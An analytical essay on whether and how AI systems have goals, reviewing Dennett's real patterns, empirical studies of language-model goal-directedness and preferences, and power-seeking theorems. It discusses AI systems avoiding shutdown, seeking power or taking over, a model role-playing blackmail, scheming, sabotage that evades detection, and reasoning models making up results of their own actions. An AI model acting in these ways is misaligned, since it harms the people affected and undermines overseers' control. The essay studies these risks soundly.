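Dennett once made the intentional stance sound like a matter of convenience, writing that whether something is an intentional system is "settled pragmatically" (quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, 2011). He later defended a stronger view, which *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) introduces with pictures made of dots.

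Each picture has 900 dots, printed as five black bars on white, with some of the dots changed at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It may take fewer to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Suppose that describing the bars takes 50 bits. If a share n of the dots has changed, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about

900 × [−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)] bits.

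With 1% of the dots changed, the whole message takes about 50 + 73 = 123 bits. With 25% changed, it takes 780, which is still a saving. With half changed, it takes 950, so sending the dots directly would be shorter.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. So the bars are real in the picture with 25% noise, even for someone who can't see them, but not in the one with 50%.

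He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a single rule about their neighbours. Nothing in this world is hidden or left to chance. Mathematicians have proved that a big enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so an arrangement could play chess against itself. Anyone could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could instead work out the best move and predict that. She would occasionally be wrong, because the program might play badly, but she would do far less work.

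Dennett accepts that two observers can find different real patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones predicts what Ella will do using a simple account of her beliefs and desires, and expects many errors. Brown uses a more complicated account and expects few. Both may get rich by betting on their predictions. They may disagree about an important decision, and whoever is wrong can reasonably attribute the mistake to the errors he already expected. Dennett thinks that in some such cases no deeper fact makes one account the true one. An account can still be plainly wrong, for instance if its defender has to explain each failure with a more far-fetched excuse.

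Dennett says the philosopher Richard Rorty holds that such patterns are "only in the eyes of the beholders". Dennett replies that astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but while people have got rich by selling those patterns, nobody has got rich by betting on them.

Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that several interpretations can be equally valid, and conclude from this that objective measurement is impossible. On Dennett's view this doesn't follow, because how much each interpretation helps with prediction doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They disagree largely about whether an objective answer has to be the only one.

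Other philosophers have tried to say how much is up to the observer. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister holds that a pattern is an objective feature of data but gains significance only when an observer picks it out. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism, and proposes that a system has a pattern only if a short program can interpret the system as having it. This would rule out finding a chess game in random dots by inventing a code as complicated as the dots.

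### Ignorance or a regularity

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah distinguishes two meanings of "it has a goal." It might mean that we know so little about a system that our best guess is that it pursues a goal, or that the goal predicts very accurately what the system will do in new situations.

People have made many such guesses out of ignorance. They attributed rain and wind to gods, and the complexity of living things to a designer. Biologists who understand natural selection can now predict roughly how long an evolutionary change will take, which they couldn't do by assuming only that evolution optimises reproductive fitness.

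Shah gives a similar example from AI. If all we know about OpenAI Five is that it is good at winning its video game, we might expect it to cope with any tactic. Someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can infer that it never encountered certain tactics, such as opponents standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly.

The difference matters most in situations unlike any the system has faced. Suppose someone predicts that an AI will resist being switched off because shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal. We should take this prediction seriously if attributing that goal to the system has let us predict its behaviour accurately in many unfamiliar situations. But if "goal" only expresses our ignorance, the prediction is a default guess applied to an extreme case, where we should be much less certain.

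The chess player in the Game of Life shows that a goal can be useful even to an observer who knows the only law of physics and the state of every cell. In practice, she may still predict the machine best by asking which move would win. But knowing that it wants checkmate would not help her predict an accident Dennett mentions, in which stray debris could drift in and break the machine in the middle of a game.

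One way to find out which reading fits a system is to have two people predict what it will do in increasingly strange situations. One knows only its supposed goal, and the other knows how engineers built and trained it. The person who knows only a chess engine's goal should predict its moves well in any legal position, including ones that nobody has ever played, but she will wrongly expect the engine to try to stop someone from switching it off.

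## What the evidence shows about language models

With a language model, it can be unclear what a goal would belong to, as well as whether there is a goal at all. People who disagree about whether a chess engine wants checkmate agree that the engine is what would want it. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The same network may be coaching one person for a job interview while playing the villain in another person's story. If the villain says he is going to escape from his creators, it isn't obvious whether the network wants to escape, only the villain does, or nobody does.

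### What the goal would belong to

A language model's goal might belong to the trained weights, which are the same in every conversation, or to the character that the network is playing. Developers train most chat models to play a helpful assistant, but a prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers, can make the model play a different character. *Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* points out that suitable prompts can produce characters more goal-directed than the usual assistant.

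A goal might also exist only within a single run, from the prompt to the end of the model's output, or it might belong to a larger system made up of the model, its tools and its instructions. A model that only answers questions becomes part of such a system when someone writes a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step toward a goal and carries out its answers.

| What has the goal | What the goal would survive | What would remove it |
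|---|---|---|
| The weights | A new prompt or a new character | Retraining the network |
| The character | A new task for the same character | A prompt that calls up a different character |
| A single run | Obstacles during the run | Starting again from the same prompt |
| The model with its tools and instructions | Possibly even a change of model | Rewriting the instructions |

In one experiment, the preferences a model expressed depended heavily on the character it was playing. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, play various American politicians and choose between pairs of outcomes. From these choices, they estimated how highly each politician seemed to value each outcome. The correlation was 0.98 between the values for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 between those for Sanders and Donald Trump. The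 weights were the same throughout. This doesn't prove that the weights have no preferences, since an actor can play both men without giving up his own opinions. But a preference in the weights would have to affect the choices of whichever character the model was playing.

A goal in a prompt normally lasts only as long as the prompt. A travel assistant looks for cheap flights when a user asks for the cheapest, then for fast ones when the next user asks for the fastest. If it recommended the same airline to both users when neither had asked for it, that tendency would persist across prompts. It still might not be a goal, because the airline's name could be the most common one in the training data. It would look much more like a goal if the assistant found new arguments for the airline whenever a user rejected the old ones.

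Many arguments about dangerous AI concern goals that persist in this way. Goals given in a prompt are much easier to study, because researchers know what they are.

### Whether a model tries as hard as it can

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability to do it, or it may have the ability but not fully use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define a model's goal-directedness as its tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal.

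In one task, the model has to pick two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements would cut it to 0.2 centimetres. A model that is really trying should therefore measure each block several times.

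Everitt and colleagues first ask the model to do nothing except find the height of one block, which shows how accurately it can measure. They then simulate the towers that a model with this accuracy would build, and compare them with the towers that the real model builds:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

Suppose choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, the model could reach 17 if it measured as well as it can, and its actual towers average 16.5. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

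The other tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model only has to name the best division. In another, it also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear. The hardest version adds the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

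Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when instructed to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability would have allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues counted how many times each model measured a single block and, except for the Gemini models, when they recorded how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Models therefore seem to have a trait that stays consistent across prompts, but it is closer to diligence than to a goal. It affects how hard a model works on whatever task it is given and doesn't tell us what the model would do without one.

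These results support a looser notion of a goal, one that doesn't require a utility function. The researchers decided that taller towers were better, and they didn't need to know how the model would rank anything else. The method has weaknesses, though. Developers train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be following that training. The score depends on the assumption that a model shows its full ability on the small tasks, and all the tasks involve blocks. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the results of their own actions, which made systematic testing difficult.

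### Reading a model's map of a maze

A model may also take a wrong turn while still pursuing its goal because its internal map of its surroundings is wrong, just as someone trying to get to a meeting may walk past the right door because she misremembers the building. To detect such cases, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares what a model does with what researchers can read from its internal activity.

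GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released in 2025, received a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like. The model chose the best move less often on larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating or mirroring the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as going right.

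In some grids the model had to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal, and it succeeded every time. With the door removed, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in about two thirds of runs.

The researchers suspect that this comes from the model's training, since keys usually lead to progress in games. If so, it is a small example of a tendency that nobody requested in the prompt. But the instructions explained what the key symbol meant, which may have suggested that keys mattered. Researchers could learn more by telling the model that it loses points for picking up a useless key, and seeing whether it then avoids the key.

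To recover the model's internal map of the grid, the researchers trained a probe on activations from just before the model began to reason in words. The probe classified each square as empty, a wall, the goal or the model itself. It was right for about 70% to 76% of squares, depending on grid size. It rarely missed the goal, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too, and it was less reliable about walls. Its single best guess for the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

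They then worked out the best moves on this imprecise decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% on average were correct on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the layout, although some would match by luck, since there are only four possible moves and more than one may be best. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were correct on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one, so the probe probably misses some of the model's information about the layout.

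Another decoder tried to read the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5% of the time from those recorded afterwards. From the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Part of that difference may arise only because paths often continue in a straight line. After reasoning, the map and the later moves became harder to read. The researchers think this is because the model had shifted from the general layout to its next step.

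The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B uses this information is weaker than the evidence from the Sokoban network, which researchers could redirect by editing its plans. Swapping in activations from a grid with the goal somewhere else changed GPT-OSS-20B's moves only when the swap covered every layer at once, either at the text of the map or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the text of the map is almost the same as showing the model a different map.

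The experiment supports saying that the model had a goal in the looser sense during a run, because the model could combine several steps to reach that goal in many different layouts. The experiment provides no evidence of a utility function, and the main goal came from the prompt.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

The best evidence for utility functions in language models comes from asking them what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, the United States adopting a carbon tax, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They tested 23 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

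There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a selection and fitted a utility function to the answers. Models don't always answer the same question in the same way, so each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which is large if the model's opinion of it fluctuates. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

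where Φ is the function that converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities on comparisons they had left out of the fitting, which goes further than Shah's method of writing down a function after seeing the behaviour. The utilities predicted these comparisons better for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences. Random answers would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%.

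In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require. Probes also recovered utilities more accurately from larger models' activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

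Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They have shown that a utility function can summarize a model's stated preferences compactly and accurately, but not that the model tries to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Even the question about the painting only required an answer, and no model had to overcome an obstacle or give anything up to get what it preferred. These models may have preferences that fit a utility function very well and still not act on them unless prompted.

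The result also depends on whether the answers are stable. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the survey with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different wordings and labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated. However, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to surveys of cultural values varied a great deal with the format of the questions. Both findings could be correct, because a ranking of options as different as a parrot and an asteroid can stay much the same while choices between more similar options change. Claims about finer differences, such as that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, therefore need more caution than the overall ranking.

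The order of the options also affected the answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and counting such answers as an even split made the utilities fit better across many models.

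But a model that couldn't rank the two options might behave the same way. Improving one option slightly would help distinguish the two cases, as with the woman who had no preference between teaching and nursing. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it still answers "A", its preferences are incomplete. The three sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish these cases, and the fitted function treats both as a tie. The survey is therefore much better evidence that models' preferences are transitive than that they are complete.

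### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a model steadily pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. If four runs give 12, 12, 14 and 14, the average is 13, so bias² is 9, the variance is 1, and error-incoherence is 10%. If the four runs give 7, 13, 7 and 13, the average is right, so all of the error is variance and error-incoherence is 100%. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers use a version of the formula that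 works with probabilities.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the rise, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

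The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally or less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

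Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistics predicts. An agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems doing complex tasks to fail more often in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

Several critics think this goes too far. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that *The Hot Mess of AI* switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. The paper's conference abstract does say only "incoherence", and the longer name used in another version is clearer. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. A third, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues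 that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

The consistency of a model's mistakes is a poor guide to whether it has a goal. A student who wants to pass an exam will still make inconsistent mistakes if she guesses at the hardest questions, and if she has learned a wrong formula, she will make the same mistake every time without wanting to. A saboteur who spoiled answers at random to avoid detection would appear incoherent even though he had a single goal.

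Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can also rise when both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, variance has halved, but its share of the error has risen from 20% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge their study's most important limit. They believe that, in their tasks, training rewarded something close to what people wanted. They worry that where the two differ, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. Their results count against the idea that these models' mistakes on ordinary tasks mostly serve a steady hidden goal, but they aren't evidence that the models have a utility function or a looser goal. They also provide little evidence about whether a model has a goal it would pursue only when it had the chance.

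### Goals of their own or parts they play

Mazeika and colleagues argue that preferences that become more consistent as models grow can't be haphazard repetition of the training data. Others point to how models behave. In an online discussion about whether capable systems will be coherent, one participant thought that early reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet plainly liked to complete tasks, and that this was true of the models in general, not just of particular runs.

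Another participant answered that a system that liked completing tasks would try to get more of them, by asking for work or trying to persuade users to provide it. These models do neither, the participant said, and in each run the model seems to be trying to follow its instructions. The first participant disagreed, citing experiments on o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which researchers removed possible explanations one at a time and found that neither instruction-following nor confusion was enough to explain the models' behavior.

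MIRI's argument that long tasks require goal-oriented behaviour doesn't depend on what is in the weights. If developers build systems that can complete such tasks, the goal may belong to the run or to the whole system, even if the network has no lasting goal. On this view, a manager would learn much more about an AI system's goal by reading its instructions and watching what it does over a whole project than by asking the model about topics such as parrots and carbon taxes.

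People who favour a role-play account can accept much of this evidence. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned how many kinds of people talk and act, including people with goals. When a prompt begins a story about a machine about to be shut down, the model may continue with what such a machine usually does in stories. The survey of preferences also fits this account fairly well. Larger models from different companies have more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much of the same text.

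*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) questions the quality of the evidence for AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach human language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that people who study scheming risk making the same mistakes. A striking transcript of a model trying to avoid shutdown is an anecdote until someone reports how often the model does this, and how often it does something equally odd when nothing is at stake.

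This is a good reason to want better experiments, but it doesn't show that models lack goals. A model that is only playing a role can also do harm. If a model with access to a company's email plays a character who blackmails people, the victims receive real threats. The role-play account does change when we should expect this to happen. A goal in the weights could affect behavior under almost any prompt, while a character's goal should appear only when something in the prompt or the surrounding text calls up that character.

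Researchers can test this by giving the same model many different roles and, in each, a chance to pursue the suspected goal at the expense of its assigned task. They should also block the easiest route to the goal, to see whether the model looks for another. If the model pursues the same goal as an assistant, a tax adviser and a villain, the goal is probably in the weights, and changing the prompt won't remove it. If it pursues the goal only as a villain, developers need to find out which prompts lead it to play that role, including prompts that weren't meant to.

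## Which goals make a capable system dangerous

Nobody would worry about a model that pursued the same goal in every role if that goal were to end each reply with a full stop. Many people who study AI risk think that a very capable system could be disastrous if its goal were to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, even though that sounds just as harmless. The system could calculate more digits with more computers, but people need those computers and the electricity that runs them for other things.

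The general form of this argument is the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012, arguing that certain achievements would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Later writers have grouped most of these as power.

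The thesis implies danger only if an agent meets two conditions that Ngo sets in *AGI safety from first principles*. Its final goals must be large enough to benefit from power, and it must pursue power even to extreme outcomes. A system that only wants to finish one wedding cake by Friday fails the first condition, because it would gain little from a second bakery. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate the second condition with countries. A state may seek power without obliterating all its competitors, because it may also care at least a little about the people who live in them.

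Ngo warns against relying on human experience to judge the thesis. People save money whatever they plan to do with it, which can make the thesis seem obvious. But evolution also gave people a direct drive for power, so it is hard to tell how much human ambition comes from working out what power would be useful for.

### Three routes to power

A system could seek power as a means to something else, want it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming for it. The pi calculator would be an example of the first. Ngo suggests that the second might happen if agents that competed in a small environment during training came to want to outcompete each other everywhere. The third could happen if a hospital let a scheduling program take over more decisions each year, until nobody there could run the hospital without it.

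Most of the literature is about systems that seek power as a means to some other goal. Giving a system only modest final goals might prevent this, but wouldn't help if power were itself the final goal. People could also hand power to a system that never sought it, whatever its goals.

### One way to stop and nine ways to go on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses the thesis as theorems. Shah, who had criticised coherence arguments a year earlier, was a co-author. The paper considers an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, and examines what the best policy would be for most ways of assigning the rewards.

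Suppose an agent can either shut itself down for good or carry on and then settle permanently in any one of nine other states. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the state it ends up in matters. Each of the ten states has a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each is therefore equally likely to have the highest reward, so carrying on is optimal for 90% of reward functions and shutting down for the other 10%.

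The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards in this way. If we shuffle any ten different numbers and assign one to each state, the highest lands on shutdown in exactly a tenth of the possible arrangements. Turner and colleagues use this kind of shuffling in their proofs.

They define the power of a state roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The average highest value among n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1), so in this example shutdown has a power of 1/2 and carrying on has a power of 9/10. The two measures usually agree, but in some environments the option with more power is worse under most reward functions, because very large gains under a few reward functions can raise the average without changing which option is best under most of them.

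The general theorem guaranteed only that avoiding shutdown would be optimal for at least half the shuffled versions of a reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three quarters in a small example and showed that the tendency can get stronger as the number of alternatives grows. The paper suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million reward functions of this kind would favour dying immediately.

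These results depend on what the rewards are for and on how likely each reward is. The table varies the ten-state example.

| What the agent values at random | Carrying on is best for |
|---|---|
| Where it ends up, with the same odds for every state | 90% |
| Where it ends up, but with a value between 0 and 2 for shutdown | 45% |
| Only which button it presses first | 50% |
| The whole history of the world, with two successive choices among nine if it carries on | 98.8% |
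| The full list of its own moves, including moves that do nothing after shutdown | 50% |

The second row shows that developers could reverse the result by making shutdown more attractive. In the fourth, carrying on leads to 81 possible histories and shutdown to one, so carrying on is the better choice in 81 cases out of 82. In the last row, an agent that has shut down still has 81 possible lists of moves, although none of the moves has any effect, so carrying on no longer has an advantage. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot also scores moves in this way, because it gives points for actions whatever they achieve.

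The 98.8% isn't alarming by itself. Most random ways of valuing histories are arbitrary lists of approved and disapproved histories, which nobody would ordinarily call goals. In every row, the calculation also counts reward functions without accounting for how likely developers are to produce each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

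The theorems are about optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramár later extended the analysis to goals that an agent learns in training. They argued that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Power, as the theorems define it, means having good options, which need not leave anyone else with worse ones. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks such power would disempower others.

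### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that power would be useful to an agent that had it. The second, which arguments for catastrophe need, is that the agent would be rational to pursue power, given the costs, the risk of failure and its other options. Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also thinks we should treat the two claims separately.

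Gallow argues that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the claim that a superintelligent system could become rich or powerful with hardly any downside assumes something about what the system wants. The thesis was supposed to hold without such assumptions. For example, if a system's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, building up resources first would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

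Gallow then imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random, and asks whether she would favour any kind of choice. With n options, he counts her as biased towards one if she has more than a 1/n chance of choosing it. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires as they are, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources as such.

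The bias towards later choices explains most of the 90% in the ten-state example, but Gallow says it isn't the same as a bias towards survival or power. A robot that locked itself in an empty vault would survive but have almost no choices left. The distinction is correct, but it may not be very reassuring, because in most situations that people worry about, such as an engineer being about to shut the system down, the system would have far more choices later if it kept running.

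Even the bias towards keeping the same desires has exceptions. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it changes the agent's goal to pressing the right button as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes the goal back. The agent best achieves its original goal by letting that goal change. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler go further and argue that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to preserve its goals.

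Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He objects that the earlier theorems assume an agent adds up rewards over time and faces particular kinds of environment. His version allows any ranking of final outcomes and any finite sequence of choices and chance events. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he mainly assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent prefers, and that no utility function is impossible. The second row of the table violates the first assumption.

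Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this may not help us predict much. Suppose an agent can run either a hospital or an army. Each position would let it do some things the other wouldn't, so we may not be able to tell which gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The problem largely disappears if one of its options is nearly absolute power, since that would let it do whatever a hospital director or a general could. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of taking over completely. But Tarsney's agents all maximise expected utility, so his results don't apply directly to systems with the looser kinds of goal.

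### How far the goal reaches

An agent that cares only about the near future has less reason to seek power, because power takes time to acquire and use. The ten-state example can show how much less. Suppose that the agent has to pass through a corridor, with a random reward of its own, before it reaches any of the nine states. Suppose also that it values each step's reward only γ times as much as the reward one step earlier. If s is the reward for shutdown, c the reward in the corridor and m the highest reward among the nine states, it should carry on when

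(1 − γ)c + γm > s.

On average, c is 0.5 and m is 0.9, so this holds for a share of 0.5 + 0.4γ of all reward functions. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead and favours carrying on for half of them. The share rises to 70% at γ = 0.5 and approaches 90% as γ approaches 1.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks AI systems with quite short-term goals could do valuable work, including monitoring other systems for suspicious behaviour and helping with safety research. He expects companies to want systems that pursue results over some years, but sees no strong commercial reason to build one that tries to shape the entire future of the universe.

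A short horizon protects people only if gaining power takes longer than the horizon. If a system could take over a data centre in ten minutes, a goal with a deadline this evening would leave it plenty of time. A goal can also cover a tiny area and still require a great deal of power. Keeping one room at 20 degrees for the next ten thousand years would mean securing an energy supply and preventing anyone from demolishing the building.

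A goal may also grow in scope. Ngo points out that humans evolved in small groups, but some now want to influence the whole world for centuries. He expects developers to want AI systems to generalise in this way too, since a system that runs a company has to choose actions based on their worldwide effects over years or decades.

### When enough is enough

An agent that wants a hundred chairs may never finish if it maximises the probability of having made a hundred, because it can always become more certain that it has. It may therefore be no safer than an agent that wants as many chairs as possible, even though its goal seems to have an end point.

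Suppose the agent has counted its chairs and there is a 1% chance that it miscounted. Each recount halves this chance, so the first adds 0.5 percentage points to its probability of success, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. If a recount is as bad for the agent as losing 0.1 percentage points, it stops after three. If recounting has no downside for the agent, it never stops, even though its goal has an upper limit, and it may also buy better cameras and hire guards.

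Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares use this idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, they argue that an AI with many complicated preferences could always use more matter and energy to get what it wants "a little more reliably". Carlsmith replies that a small benefit from taking over the world doesn't mean that the AI will try. It may dislike what it would have to do, or the consequences of failing. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have practically no downside for the AI.

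Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If anything that makes success more likely promotes the goal, the chair-maker has a reason for every recount. An agent built to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success would have no reason to keep counting, but it would also have no reason to reject a qualifying plan that involves seizing the workshop next door. An agent with aspirations instead of a maximum has the same problem, unless its designers also limit how extreme its actions can be.

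A quantiliser, which is what Taylor called her proposed system that chooses at random among the best few per cent of actions, deals with this by staying close to ordinary behaviour. Start with a list of actions and how often people would normally take each one. Rank them by how well they serve the goal, keep the best 10%, weighted by how common they are, and choose from these at random. Let p(a) be how often people take action a, and let h(a) be the harm it does, which is never less than 0. The quantiliser can't choose any action more than ten times as often as people do, so

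expected harm ≤ 10 × the sum of p(a)h(a) over all actions.

Suppose that one business plan in 10,000 is a fraud that costs its victims £1 million, and that the others are harmless. Choosing plans as people normally do has an expected harm of £100. A quantiliser that picks at random from the most profitable 10% of plans will pick the fraud once in 1,000 times if the fraud is among them, which raises the expected harm to £1,000. A maximiser will pick the fraud every time if it is the most profitable plan.

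The guarantee depends on the quality of the list of ordinary actions. It also weakens when the system makes several separate choices. After five choices from the best 10%, a harmful sequence could be 100,000 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, though choosing a whole plan at once keeps the limit at ten times. The limit also applies to useful plans, which makes the system less capable. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantiliser will find one at most once in 100,000 attempts on average.

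### Rules about conduct

Carlsmith would rather rely on motives about actions than on motives about distant results. An agent with a rule against lying refuses to tell a lie even if telling it would save the agent from telling five others later. It isn't trying to minimise lies in the world, so it has no reason to seize control of the newspapers. Someone can ask such an agent to make money without breaking the law, provided it is motivated both to make money and to obey the law.

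A rule like this can be safe even if the system doesn't understand it as people do. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs in certain other cases. If the AI tried to fill the universe with schmonesty, even a slight difference might be disastrous. If it only used schmonesty to reject lies, the difference would matter only when a situation exposed it and the resulting mistake was dangerous. He compares this to image recognition. A program can identify pictures of cats reliably without having a human concept of a cat, but the picture it rates as most catlike might not look like a cat.

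This argument seems right about how much error each kind of motive can tolerate, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict where schmonesty and honesty differ. Carlsmith agrees that alien motives make prediction harder. He thinks relying on such motives to restrain AI systems smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

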